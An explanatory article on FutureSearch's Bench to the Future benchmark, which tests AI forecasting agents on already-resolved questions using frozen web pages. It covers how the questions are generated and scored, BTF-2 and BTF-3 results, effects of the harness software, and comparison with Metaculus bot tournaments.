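# Bench to the Future: FutureSearch's Benchmark for AI Forecasting Agents on Already-Resolved Questions

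## How the benchmark works

Bench to the Future (BTF) is a benchmark for AI systems that forecast events. FutureSearch, a startup that sells AI research and forecasting, released the first edition in June 2025 and has released two more since. Every question is about an event whose outcome is already known. A forecasting agent is a language model that searches the web and reads pages in several steps before it answers. In BTF, the agent has to forecast the event using only pages that FutureSearch saved before the outcome, a method called pastcasting.

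FutureSearch has a commercial interest in the results because it sells a forecasting service that uses the same agent that leads its BTF-2 leaderboard. It also has close ties to Metaculus, whose live forecasting tournaments are the main outside check on its claims. FutureSearch's chief executive, Dan Schwarz, used to be chief technology officer at Metaculus, and the company lists five other staff members who came from there.

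### Why replay old questions

The usual way to test a forecaster is to ask about the future and wait. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) explains that if a team changes its bot's instructions today, a live tournament shows whether the change helped only months later, when the questions resolve. By then the news, the mix of questions and the rival bots have all changed, and nobody can rerun the last quarter with the old instructions. Testing also requires many questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) point out that a few outcomes can't distinguish a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one, because each event happens or fails to happen only once.

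Old questions can be graded immediately, but an agent with a search engine may look up the answers. Limiting the search to pages from before a certain date is not enough, because publishers update pages and often leave the old date on them. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 resolved questions. For 41% of them, at least one page that passed the filter revealed the answer.

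*Bench to the Future* (Wildman, Bosse and colleagues, 2025) describes a test designed to be "realistic, hermetic, and repeatable". The agent does real research on a large body of web pages, which should include nothing from after the question date, and every run uses the same pages. FutureSearch says that testing a change to an agent now yields about 1,900 graded answers within hours and costs roughly $2,000 for one pass through the questions.

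Saved pages do not help if the model learned the outcome during training. Its training cutoff, the date its training data ends, must therefore precede the events being forecast. New models have later cutoffs, so each edition goes out of date and FutureSearch has to write another.

| Edition | Released | Questions | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 edition | June 2025 | 299 | Early 2025 |
| BTF-2 | April 2026 | 1,417, all yes/no | October to December 2025 |
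| BTF-3 | Mid-2026 | At first 1,907 (1,515 yes/no, 392 numeric); later 2,386 (2,015 yes/no, 371 numeric) | Asked as of late April or May 2026, resolving over the following months |

In an early draft of their paper on the second edition, Liptay and colleagues called the first edition's questions "easy, correlated". Correlation matters because ten questions that depend on the same event provide little more information than one. Sources give different question counts for BTF-3. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI benchmarks, lists the earlier count of 1,907 in its catalogue entry, *BTF-3*, while FutureSearch lists 2,386 on its own results page. The number of numeric questions fell between the two counts, so the larger set is not just the smaller one with additions.

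### Writing and resolving the questions

Language models wrote the questions for BTF-2 between September 27 and October 2, 2025. Bosse and colleagues started from 2,500 seeds, which are pieces of text that tie the questions to something real. Of these, 2,000 were news articles they found through the news databases GDELT and Media Cloud, and 500 were explanations of revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500. Without seeds, the models tended to propose topics that were too broad to settle or did not match current facts.

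For each seed, an agent searched the live web and drafted one to seven questions, 14,073 in all. In earlier trials without the search, models had written questions that looked plausible but made no sense, such as whether a space mission would fly by the end of 2025 when its launch had already been moved to 2026. Another agent then added exact resolution criteria to every draft.

Most of the draft questions failed the checks that followed. One agent rated each question's overall quality and another rated its ambiguity, both on a scale of "bad", "meh", "good" and "great", and a question needed "great" from both. A separate agent judged whether software could resolve the question later, and only questions rated "very certainly yes" passed. A quick trial forecast was meant to catch trivial questions, but so few forecasts fell below 2% or above 98% that the team kept those questions. Removing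 duplicates left 1,499 questions. Outside forecasters reviewed 149 of them, accepting 75%, judging 17% resolvable but trivial or uninteresting, and rejecting 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

Resolution was automatic too. In January 2026, three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up the outcome of each question. When they disagreed, as they did on 131 questions, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 acted as tiebreaker. The system resolved 436 questions Yes and 1,058 No, and annulled 5. One recurring type of question, about whether a large institution would act on an announcement within about three months, almost always resolved No.

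To see how far these answers could be trusted, an expert forecaster resolved 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, at about 13 minutes each. The automatic system had four of them wrong: it had confused Yes and No on two, and had failed to annul another two. Bosse and colleagues turned this into an error rate by assuming beforehand that every possible rate was equally likely. In practice that means adding one imaginary error and one imaginary success to the sample:

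(4 + 1) / (100 + 2) = 4.9%

The 95% interval runs from 1.6% to 9.8%. The expert annulled three of the 100 questions, and the same calculation gives an estimate of 3.9% for the share that need annulment, with an interval from 1.1% to 8.4%. Bosse and colleagues compare this with a historical rate of about 8% at Metaculus, where people write the questions, and conclude that their system matches or exceeds human quality. "Matches" is fair, but 8% lies inside their interval, so a sample of 100 cannot establish that machine-written questions need annulment less often.

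Agents do badly with databases that require filling in a form, and with obscure events that may not have happened. One question was whether OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, would add at least five Venezuela-related names to its sanctions list. The Gemini agents resolved it incorrectly because they took a lack of search results about such an addition to mean that there was none.

*Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) introduced BTF-2, which kept 1,417 of the 1,499 questions after dropping any with ambiguous criteria, a risk of wrong resolution, or an outcome that was knowable before the question was posed. The error rates above are for the pool that BTF-2 came from, so BTF-2 itself probably has somewhat lower rates. FutureSearch also automates the questions for BTF-3, but the hand-checked sample comes from the 2025 pool.

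One of the 1,417 questions was whether Nigeria's Academic Staff Union of Universities (ASUU) would declare a nationwide strike lasting at least seven consecutive days between October 15 and December 31, 2025. The criteria, which run to several hundred words, define seven days as 168 uninterrupted hours, require a declaration by the union's national leadership, and exclude any strike that began before October 15. ASUU had begun a two-week warning strike on October 13, so a forecaster who only skimmed the criteria could have thought the answer was already Yes.

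### Saving the web

The frozen corpus is the set of web pages that FutureSearch saves for a question before the question resolves. Each BTF-2 question has from 6,000 to 19,000 pages, with an average of about 10,100. Across all questions, there are about 16.2 million documents, of which about 8.7 million are unique.

FutureSearch built its tools for collecting web pages for another of its benchmarks, which tests agents on web research in general. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes how they work. A program searches for background on the subject, then uses the results to write more specific searches, which lead to further searches. Once the list of pages is complete, a second program downloads them and converts them to plain formatted text. The team did not let an agent choose the pages, because that might favour agents that search in the same way. They also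 wanted a large and varied collection with much of the noise of a real web search, so that agents would still have to find the useful page.

Agents search the saved pages through RetroSearch, a tool that imitates Google. One query goes through five steps:

1. RetroSearch runs the query as a live Google search, through a commercial service called Serper.
2. It looks up the resulting pages in its own database and in other archives, such as the public web archive Common Crawl.
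3. It removes every page that it does not find there.
4. A small language model writes a new preview snippet for each remaining page, using the beginning of the saved text.
5. RetroSearch returns the list to the agent in the format of ordinary Google results.

The benchmark replaces Google's snippets with new ones because Google's could quote the page as it reads today. The order of the results still comes from the live search and may hint at what became important later, though Bosse and colleagues assumed this effect was minimal. When the agent opens a page, it gets the saved copy. Each question has its own cutoff dates, which FutureSearch enforces on the server, so an agent cannot get around them by wording a request differently.

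An agent cannot find a decisive page that the collection missed, however well it searches. Common Crawl fills only some of the gaps, because most news sites block its crawler. When an agent keeps getting a BTF-2 question wrong, a missing page is one of the explanations Liptay and colleagues could not rule out.

### What the agent does

The agent starts at the anchor date, the simulated "now" of the question. It works in a loop known as ReAct, in which the model reasons about what it needs, calls a tool, reads the result and reasons again. In BTF-2 it has 10 rounds of tool calls, and it can run several searches and page reads at once in each round. A typical run takes five to six minutes and makes 10 to 20 calls. The agent sees 50 to 300 snippets and reads 5 to 20 pages in full. The average cost per question was $0.14 to $0.55, depending on the model. BTF-3 runs are bigger, with dozens of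 searches and dozens of pages, and cost about $1 each with a leading model.

For the main comparison in BTF-2, Liptay and colleagues used the same harness (the software around the model) for all agents. They gave the agents short instructions to research the question, write a brief rationale, and give a probability between 0 and 100.

In the published log of one run on the strike question, an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 started with three broad searches about ASUU and then read reports from Nigerian news sites. Partway through, it wrote in its notes that the warning strike already counted, an easy mistake to make given the criteria. It corrected this two steps later and spent its remaining searches on what the union would do when the warning strike ended. After 10 searches and 7 page reads, the agent answered 72%. The latest events in its notes were from October 21. On October 22 the union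 suspended the warning strike, no qualifying strike followed, and the question resolved No. FutureSearch's own forecaster, which combines several methods, had given 30%.

### Scoring yes/no questions

FutureSearch scores yes/no forecasts with the Brier score. For each question, take the forecast probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 for Yes and 0 for No. The score is the squared difference, averaged over all N questions:

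Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. On the strike question, the 72% forecast scores (0.72 − 0)² = 0.518 and the 30% forecast scores (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A forecast of 95% scores 0.90 if the question resolved No. An error in the answer key can also make a score much worse. A sensible forecast of 10% scores 0.01 if the question resolved No, but 0.81 if the answer key wrongly lists Yes.

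The Brier score also rewards honesty. Suppose the true chance of an event is q. The expected score of a forecast p is then

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is zero when p equals q, so a forecaster does best on average by giving the probability it believes. The forecaster can't change the other term. If the true chance of a strike was 30%, even a forecaster who gave exactly 30% could expect a score of 0.21. For the same reason, one question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If the union had gone on strike, the 72% forecast would have scored 0.078 and the 30% forecast 0.49.

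With many questions, the score can be split into three parts. Bosse and colleagues sort the forecasts into ten bins by probability. For each bin, n is the number of forecasts, f is their average, and r is the share of those events that happened. The share of Yes outcomes in the whole set is b. Then, apart from small differences due to the binning,

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration − refinement

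- Uncertainty = b(1 − b). It depends only on the questions and is the same for every forecaster.
- Calibration = (1/N) × Σ n(f − r)². It is low when events that get a 70% forecast happen about 70% of the time.
- Refinement = (1/N) × Σ n(r − b)². It is high when the forecaster separates the events that happen from those that do not.

FutureSearch counts 385 Yes outcomes in BTF-2, or 27.2% of the questions, so uncertainty is 0.272 × 0.728 = 0.198. A forecaster who answered 27.2% every time would have perfect calibration and no refinement, and would score 0.198. This baseline is harder to beat than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, and reaching it takes no research once the share of Yes outcomes is known. The Claude Opus 4.6 agent had a calibration of 0.005 and a refinement of 0.073, which gives 0.198 + 0.005 − 0.073 = 0.130, close to its measured score of 0.131.

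### Scoring numeric questions

BTF-3 added questions whose answer is a number. For these, the agent gives a probability distribution, and FutureSearch scores it with a ranked probability score, which extends the Brier score. This method generally sets several thresholds across the range of possible answers. At each threshold, the distribution implies a probability that the true value is at or below it, and the squared error of that probability is calculated as it would be for a yes/no forecast. The score is the average of these errors.

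In an invented example, an agent forecasts the number of named storms in a hurricane season, with thresholds at 10, 15 and 20. Its distribution implies a 20% chance of at most 10 storms, 60% of at most 15, and 90% of at most 20. If there are 13 storms, the correct values are 0, 1 and 1, and the score is (0.04 + 0.16 + 0.01) / 3 = 0.07. If there are 25, all three correct values are 0, and the score rises to (0.04 + 0.36 + 0.81) / 3 = 0.40. The penalty is thus much smaller for a near miss than for a large one. FutureSearch normalizes its version to lie between 0 and 1, like the Brier score.

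The headline figure for BTF-3 is a pooled score that combines both kinds of question. FutureSearch counts each numeric question three times, on the grounds that a numeric forecast is more informative. Its own forecaster, which leads the table, scored 0.112 on the 2,015 yes/no questions and 0.123 on the 371 numeric ones:

(2,015 × 0.112 + 3 × 371 × 0.123) / (2,015 + 3 × 371) = 0.116

Numeric questions make up about 16% of the set but about 36% of the pooled score, because they have triple weight. With equal weights, the same forecaster would score 0.114.

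## What the replayed questions show about agents' accuracy

The 2025 edition compared language-model agents that do their own research with chain-of-thought forecasting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before giving a probability. Wildman and colleagues tried both methods with several models, including Anthropic's then-new Claude 4 family, and reported steady progress over time. The 2025 questions are now too old for most leading models, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

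### Four agents on BTF-2

For BTF-2, Liptay and colleagues tested agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and xAI's Grok 4.20 Beta. They then repeated the test without search tools, giving all four models the same research to read.

| Model | Brier score, own research | Calibration | Refinement | Brier score, same research | Calibration | Refinement |
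|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.005 | 0.073 | 0.153 | 0.015 | 0.061 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.012 | 0.067 | 0.141 | 0.012 | 0.069 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.010 | 0.057 | 0.156 | 0.026 | 0.068 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.003 | 0.039 | 0.163 | 0.020 | 0.056 |

When the agents did their own research, all four beat the baseline of 0.198, which is the score for always forecasting the share of questions that resolved Yes. Opus scored 34% below that baseline, Gemini 28%, GPT-5.4 24% and Grok 17%.

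Opus led Gemini by 0.012, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.021, and its leads over GPT-5.4 and Grok were larger and clearer. Liptay and colleagues also describe a clear order among the other three, but they give intervals only for the differences from Opus, so the 0.008 gap between Gemini and GPT-5.4 may be noise. Grok's score covers only 1,300 questions because of technical failures.

Grok was the least accurate agent and also the best calibrated. Liptay and colleagues compare it to a meteorologist who forecasts London's average chance of rain every day without looking at a radar. Such forecasts match the long-run frequency of rain, but they do not help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Grok did better than that, but it separated likely events from unlikely ones less well than the other agents did. The square root of refinement measures this separation as the typical distance between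 the share of Yes outcomes in a group of similar forecasts and the share in the whole set. It was about 20 percentage points for Grok and 27 for Opus.

### Research and judgment

The second test was meant to show whether Opus led because it found better evidence or because it weighed the evidence better. It used research summaries from Bosse and colleagues, whose agents had gathered material from the live web in late October 2025. A model read each summary and gave a probability in a single step. On the original pool of 1,499 questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134, GPT-5 0.149 and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.179.

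When all four models in the BTF-2 test read these summaries, Gemini 3.1 Pro moved ahead of Opus, scoring 0.141 to Opus's 0.153. FutureSearch's *Opus 4.6 does better research, Gemini 3.1 has better judgment* explains the result by saying that Opus is much better at deciding what to look for, while Gemini weighs a fixed body of evidence more accurately.

The evidence for Opus's research skill is good. Its refinement fell from 0.073 to 0.061 when it lost its search tools, which suggests it had been finding useful information missing from the summaries.

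The case for Gemini's judgment is weaker, because its score depended heavily on the prompt. A longer prompt containing forecasting advice improved Gemini's score from 0.141 to 0.129 with the same summaries, a gain as large as its lead over Opus. Liptay and colleagues give no score for Opus with that prompt and those summaries. When Opus did its own research, it scored 0.131 with either prompt.

GPT-5.4 and Grok had almost the same Brier scores in both tests because their refinement improved while their calibration worsened by about as much. Refinement probably improved because the summaries contained better information than the two agents had found for themselves. Liptay and colleagues could not explain why calibration worsened.

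### What FutureSearch's ensemble adds

FutureSearch's own forecaster is an ensemble that combines several agent runs into one forecast. On the 1,367 questions for which all the runs worked, it scored 0.119 and a single Opus agent scored 0.130, a difference of 0.011 (interval 0.006 to 0.017). The ensemble cost $1.68 per question, about three times the $0.55 for Opus.

Liptay and colleagues list five techniques that improved accuracy:

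- averaging several runs
- showing the agents forecasts on related questions
- adjusting probabilities according to how well past forecasts were calibrated
- asking a version of the question with a longer scope first
- finding and correcting biases in the written rationales

Averaging accounts for a large part of the gain. For several forecasts pᵢ of the same event, with mean p̄ and outcome o,

(p̄ − o)² = average of (pᵢ − o)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)²

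The averaged forecast thus scores better than the individual forecasts do on average, by an amount equal to the spread among them. Two Opus runs scored 0.130 each, a Gemini run 0.141 and a GPT-5.4 run 0.152, for an average of 0.138. The mean of the four forecasts scored 0.125, which is 0.013 better than that average and also better than any single run.

FutureSearch's *Run agents twice for fun and profit* recommends running the same agent more than once. It cites the 0.125 result, which comes from three different models, so it does not show how much a second Opus run alone would add. Liptay and colleagues also ran the Opus agent eight times on each of 200 hard questions. The runs fell on both sides of 50% on 75 of the questions. On another 89, all eight runs were on the wrong side, so their average would have been too.

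The plain average of four runs had a refinement of 0.081, the same as the full ensemble. The ensemble's further advantage of about 0.007 came almost entirely from calibration, which improved from 0.007 to 0.002. It is unclear how FutureSearch achieved this. In an early draft, Liptay and colleagues said the method had no explicit calibration step, though they listed recalibration among the useful techniques. They removed that statement from the published version but kept the list.

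Liptay and colleagues also compared the agents' reasoning by having Gemini 3.1 Pro rank ten habits of good human forecasters by their prominence in each written rationale. Asking why the forecast might turn out wrong was among the top three in 38% of the ensemble's rationales, but in only 10% of Opus's. This is weak evidence that the habit improves accuracy, because FutureSearch gave the ensemble's rationales a fixed structure and let the other agents write freely.

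### How much a difference of 0.010 is worth

Liptay and colleagues put the ensemble's lead in context by saying that 0.010 on the Brier score is equivalent to a 10-point advantage on every question. This is true only if the better forecast is exactly right. If the true chance of an event is q, the expected difference between the scores of a worse forecast w and a better forecast p is

(w − q)² − (p − q)²

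Suppose one forecaster says 80% and another says 70%. If the true chance is 80%, the first can expect to score 0.010 better, according to the paper. If the true chance is 90%, the expected advantage rises to 0.030. If it is 75%, both can expect the same score because their forecasts are equally far off.

Real forecasts are rarely exactly right, so a lead of 0.010 may come from a smaller advantage. If the better forecaster is always 10 points from the truth and the other errs in the same direction, an extra error of about 4 points produces that lead. In its post on averaging, FutureSearch describes an improvement of 0.005 as about 5% closer on every question. The paper's rule, which takes the square root, would give 7 points.

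### Where the best agent went wrong

A bad score can come from bad reasoning or from an unlikely outcome. To tell these apart, expert forecasters reviewed 130 of the Opus agent's forecasts. About half were its least accurate overall, and the rest did worst compared with the ensemble. The experts judged most of the 130 high quality and found significant reasoning errors in 24. Liptay and colleagues counted an error only if a second run of the agent repeated it.

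Some of the errors were in the forecasting itself. The agent sometimes showed that the most extreme version of an event was unlikely, then gave the question a low probability even though a milder version would also have counted. FutureSearch calls this "catastrophizing". In other cases the agent relied on a historical pattern after the conditions behind it had changed, or reached a good forecast and then replaced it with a more cautious one.

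In the other errors, the agent misjudged whether politicians and business leaders would do what they had said, or missed what they stood to gain. The Nigerian strike question is an example of the first kind. The agent's main evidence for its 72% forecast was a threat by the union's president, Chris Piwuna, to follow the warning strike with total action from which there would be "no going back". At the same press conference, Piwuna had said that the union would meet after the warning strike to decide when to begin an indefinite one. The agent recorded this during its research but left it out of its final answer. A second run gave 75%.

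The ensemble treated the threat more as a bargaining position. It assigned a 30% probability, taking into account that talks had made progress on five of the union's seven demands, that the union usually gives the government several weeks after suspending a warning strike, and that Nigerian universities close for Christmas. In December the union and the government signed an agreement that included a 40% pay rise.

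The second case was a Brazilian bill to promote reuse and recycling. The question was whether the lower house of Congress would approve it between October 15 and December 31, 2025. The house had put the bill on its agenda many times that year without voting on it, and industry groups had criticized the text. Opus gave approval a 30% chance, while the ensemble gave it 70% because Brazil was about to host COP30, the UN climate summit, and the government had a reason to want the bill passed by then. The house approved it on October 29, 12 days before the summit opened.

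None of the 17 searches in Opus's first run mentioned COP30 or the climate. In the second run, Opus found the summit but still gave a probability of only 35%. The agent therefore needed to see why the summit mattered, as well as do more research.

The review cannot show how common these errors are. Liptay and colleagues chose some of the forecasts by comparing them with the ensemble's, to guard against hindsight. But that comparison also depends on the outcomes, so it selects disagreements where the ensemble happened to be more accurate. The experts did not review the ensemble's worst forecasts in the same way, or look for bad reasoning behind Opus's good scores. Liptay and colleagues also note that the errors about leaders' incentives may partly reflect having so many political questions in the set.

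### The BTF-3 leaderboard

FutureSearch ran the agents on its latest BTF-3 leaderboard between June and August 2026. The words in brackets are settings for how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Agent | Pooled score (95% interval) | Yes/no questions | Numeric questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's ensemble | 0.116 (0.109–0.123) | 0.112 | 0.123 |
| Claude Opus 5 (xhigh) | 0.120 (0.113–0.128) | 0.116 | 0.128 |
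| Claude Opus 4.8 (xhigh) | 0.132 (0.125–0.139) | 0.130 | 0.135 |
| GPT-6 Astra (low) | 0.135 (0.129–0.141) | 0.137 | 0.130 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (medium) | 0.137 (0.131–0.144) | 0.139 | 0.134 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (xhigh) | 0.141 (0.134–0.148) | 0.136 | 0.150 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (xhigh) | 0.142 (0.135–0.149) | 0.139 | 0.146 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.149 (0.142–0.156) | 0.146 | 0.155 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.149 (0.143–0.155) | 0.147 | 0.152 |

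The ensemble, which now includes runs of Opus 5, leads Opus 5 alone by 0.005. Opus 5 leads every other agent by at least 0.011. All the gaps are statistically significant (p < 0.001). However, Opus 5's training data runs to May 2026, close to the anchor dates, and FutureSearch treats its position as more provisional than the others.

Opus 4.8, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are statistically tied. Sonnet 5 and Meta's Muse Spark are tied with each other and with GPT-5.6 Sol, but Opus 4.8 is clearly better than both. GPT-6 Astra also beats both, with p below 0.05, but these two results are less trustworthy because the leaderboard includes 36 comparisons, and about two would reach that level by chance even if all the agents were equally good. The two GLM models, from the Chinese company Z.ai, are tied at the bottom.

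The Claude models on the leaderboard ran at a very high effort setting and GPT-6 Astra at a low one, so the results don't show which would be more accurate at its best. The triple weight on numeric questions narrows Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-6 Astra from about 0.005 to 0.003, because Astra does better on numeric questions and worse on yes/no questions.

Scores from different editions of the benchmark can't be compared directly because the questions differ. The share of Yes outcomes alone can shift scores. Always forecasting the base rate scores 0.16 on a set with 20% Yes outcomes and 0.24 on one with 40%. The similar scores of Opus 4.6 on BTF-2 (0.131) and Opus 4.8 on the yes/no questions of BTF-3 (0.130) therefore don't show a lack of progress. Measuring progress requires comparing models on the same questions. Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 0.011 on BTF-3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Gemini 3.0 Pro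 by 0.009 on BTF-2 with the same research and prompt.

### Telling close agents apart

The gap between the ensemble and Opus 5 is significant, even though their intervals overlap for about two-thirds of their width. Each interval mostly reflects which questions happened to be in the set. A surprising outcome worsens nearly every agent's score, and comparing two agents question by question cancels out this shared effect.

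FutureSearch uses paired comparison, which subtracts one agent's score from the other's on each question. It then draws many random samples from these differences, with repeats allowed, and calculates the average of each sample. The middle 95% of these averages form the confidence interval.

The gain depends on how similar the agents' scores are. If both sets of scores have standard deviation σ and their correlation is ρ, the standard deviation of the differences is

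σ√(2(1 − ρ))

If two agents' scores are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of σ, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 1.41σ. When FutureSearch ran the same model in two harnesses, the scores had a correlation of 0.91, which lowers the standard deviation of the difference to 0.42σ and makes its confidence interval 30% as wide as it would be with no correlation.

On an earlier version of BTF-3, the ensemble led Opus 4.8 by 0.010, with an interval of about ±0.003 from 1,810 shared questions. The width of a 95% interval follows from the standard deviation s of the differences and the number of questions n:

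±1.96 × s/√n

An interval of ±0.003 therefore implies that s is about 0.065. The same comparison would have an interval of ±0.007 with 300 questions and ±0.018 with 50, and the latter is wider than the lead. Halving the interval takes four times as many questions. These figures assume that the questions are independent, and correlation between them would make the true uncertainty larger.

Even 1,900 questions are too few to separate the most closely matched models. Opus 4.8 and another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, differed by 0.0005 on the earlier version. If their differences vary as much as those above, separating them would take about 65,000 questions. Liptay and colleagues say that BTF-2 can detect differences of 0.004, but the narrowest interval they report for a comparison is about ±0.0045, and most are wider.

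FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* proposes another way to rank agents, by how consistent their forecasts are with each other. An agent might give an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. These forecasts are mathematically possible, but they imply that Austria is by far the most likely target. FutureSearch has a model look for such conflicts and revise the forecasts, then measures how much it had to change them.

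Among nine agents, those whose forecasts needed less revision were usually more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Opus 5 needed the least revision, at 0.96 points per question, and Sonnet 5 the most, at 2.04. The revisions improved all nine agents' Brier scores, by 0.0003 to 0.0031, but only four gains were statistically significant. Consistency alone does not make an agent a good forecaster, since one that always answered 50% would be perfectly consistent.

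### The effect of the harness

FutureSearch also tested how much of an agent's accuracy comes from the software around the model. It ran GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 in its own harness and in their developers' agent software, with the same prompts and questions.

GPT-5.5's score improved by 0.009 in OpenAI's software (p < 0.001), but each forecast cost about four times as much. Anthropic's software made no significant difference to Opus 4.8's score at high effort and worsened it by 0.007 at maximum effort (p = 0.04).

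That loss came from the longer forecasts. The two harnesses tied on questions asked 30 days ahead. At 60 days, Opus 4.8's Brier score on yes/no questions was 0.154 in Anthropic's software and 0.145 in FutureSearch's (p = 0.03). Anthropic's software produced the better forecast on 51% of questions, but its worst misses were larger. The evidence for this pattern is much weaker than for the GPT-5.5 result, because both p-values are close to 0.05 and FutureSearch made several comparisons.

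A gain of 0.009 from changing the harness is larger than most gaps between neighbouring agents on the leaderboard. Epoch AI lists the same model in different harnesses as separate entries in its BTF-3 results and leaves out FutureSearch's ensemble because it is not a single model.

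## How the results compare with live tournaments

Live tournaments test whether agents can forecast events that have not happened yet. They are slower than Bench to the Future, but nobody can leak the answers, and some also ask people the same questions.

### How FutureEval works

Metaculus has run tournaments for forecasting bots since 2024, under the name AI Benchmarking until February 2026 and FutureEval since then. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the Spring 2026 season ran from January 7 to April 15 and had 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. A new question opened every two hours and closed 90 minutes later. Metaculus ran about a third of the 173 bots itself to compare models, and the makers of the rest competed for $50,000.

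The ranking uses peer scores, which compare each forecast with everyone else's forecasts on the same question. Zero is average and higher is better. Metaculus adds up each bot's peer scores over the season, so a bot that skips questions usually ranks lower.

Ten Pro forecasters, whom Metaculus chooses for their track records, answered 99 of the 297 questions. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The bots forecast during the last 90 minutes of those three days and could not see the Pros' forecasts.

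Metaculus then compares a team of all ten Pros with a team of ten bots. For yes/no questions, a team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. Metaculus picks the bots that scored best on the questions the Pros did not answer, so a bot cannot get onto the team through good luck on the shared questions.

If the bot team gave probability b to the outcome that occurred and the Pro team gave it probability p, the bot team's head-to-head score on a yes/no question is

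100 × ln(b / p)

If the bots gave the outcome 60% and the Pros gave it 66%, the bots score −9.5. A score of zero means the teams did equally well.

### Bots against Pro forecasters

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | Significant lead for the Pros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | Yes |
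| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.6 to 6.1 | No |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the Summer result and its p-value, 0.935. The interval in the table is an estimate based on that p-value.

On a single yes/no question, a score of −20 means the bots gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the Pros did, and a score of −0.26 means 0.3% less. The bots clearly improved between Q2 2025 and Spring 2026, since the two intervals do not overlap. The change from Spring to Summer could easily be noise (p = 0.784).

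The Summer result does not prove that bots and Pros are equally good. The p-value means that if they were equally good, a gap of at least 0.26 points would appear in 93.5% of such seasons. The interval runs from a bot lead of about 6.6 points to a Pro lead of 6.6 points, which is more than half the Pro lead in Q3 2024.

The result also compares two teams, and the best individual Pros still did better than the best individual bots. In Spring, nine of the ten Pros outscored every bot on the shared questions. Wilson reports that four Pros did so in Summer. The result also doesn't apply to bots in general, because a team of all 274 Summer bots scored −12.08 against the Pros.

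The Pros had the better forecast on 64% of the Spring questions, but the overall result was close because, as Metaculus points out, the bots often won by larger margins. The bots scored 3.47 on numeric questions, −2.51 on yes/no questions and −5.02 on multiple-choice questions. There were only nine multiple-choice questions and 27 numeric ones, so these differences may be due to chance.

### What each design can measure

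| | BTF-3 | FutureEval, Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a result | Hours | Months |
| Can be repeated on the same questions | Yes | No |
| Scored questions | 2,386 | 297 |
| Exposure to leakage | Through training data or saved pages | Almost none, because the outcomes are still unknown |
| Comparison with people | None | Ten Pros on 99 questions |
| Who grades the forecasts | FutureSearch | Metaculus |

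BTF cannot show whether agents forecast as well as people. Human experts reviewed some of BTF-2's questions and forecasts, but Liptay and colleagues report no human forecasts on the same questions. FutureSearch lists none for BTF-3 either, and the abstract of the 2025 paper mentions only language models. The ensemble's score on BTF-3 could therefore be better or worse than a Pro forecaster's.

Human forecasts on old questions would help, but they might not be conclusive. In a May 2026 review of the field, Metaculus said it distrusted claims that AI matches top forecasters when they are based on resolved questions, because of leakage and small samples. In one case, a model beat the human crowd on 177 Metaculus questions, with a Brier score of 0.0934 to the crowd's 0.0952, but only after its developers had adjusted its probabilities to correct their calibration. Without that adjustment, which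 the crowd's forecasts did not receive, the model scored 0.0999.

BTF agents also can't be compared with the Pros by converting Brier scores into peer scores. A Brier score depends only on the forecast and the outcome, while a peer score also depends on other people's forecasts. If an event happens, a 70% forecast always has a Brier score of 0.09, but its head-to-head peer score is 34 against a rival who said 50% and −25 against one who said 90%. Converting BTF scores would therefore require the rivals' forecasts on the BTF questions.

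This leaves only rankings to compare, and even those can differ because BTF and the tournaments use different scoring rules. If an event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.1% get almost the same Brier score (0.980 and 0.998), but their head-to-head scores differ by 230 points. An agent that is occasionally certain and wrong can therefore do acceptably on BTF and badly in a tournament.

### Saved pages and the live web

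Wildman and colleagues reported in 2025 that pastcasting can produce results comparable to forecasts made with the live internet on questions that were still open. In its 2026 post on testing forecasters, FutureSearch cited the same paper for the more specific claim that rankings from pastcasting track those from live questions, but gave no figures. Similar average scores would not show that the rankings match, because two tests can have the same average and still rank the agents differently. The paper also covers only the first edition of the benchmark.

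Bosse and colleagues tested RetroSearch on Deep Research Bench, their benchmark for web research. Their agents performed comparably on 89 tasks whether they used the live web or RetroSearch's saved pages. The team collected all the results within two months to keep the two versions of the web similar.

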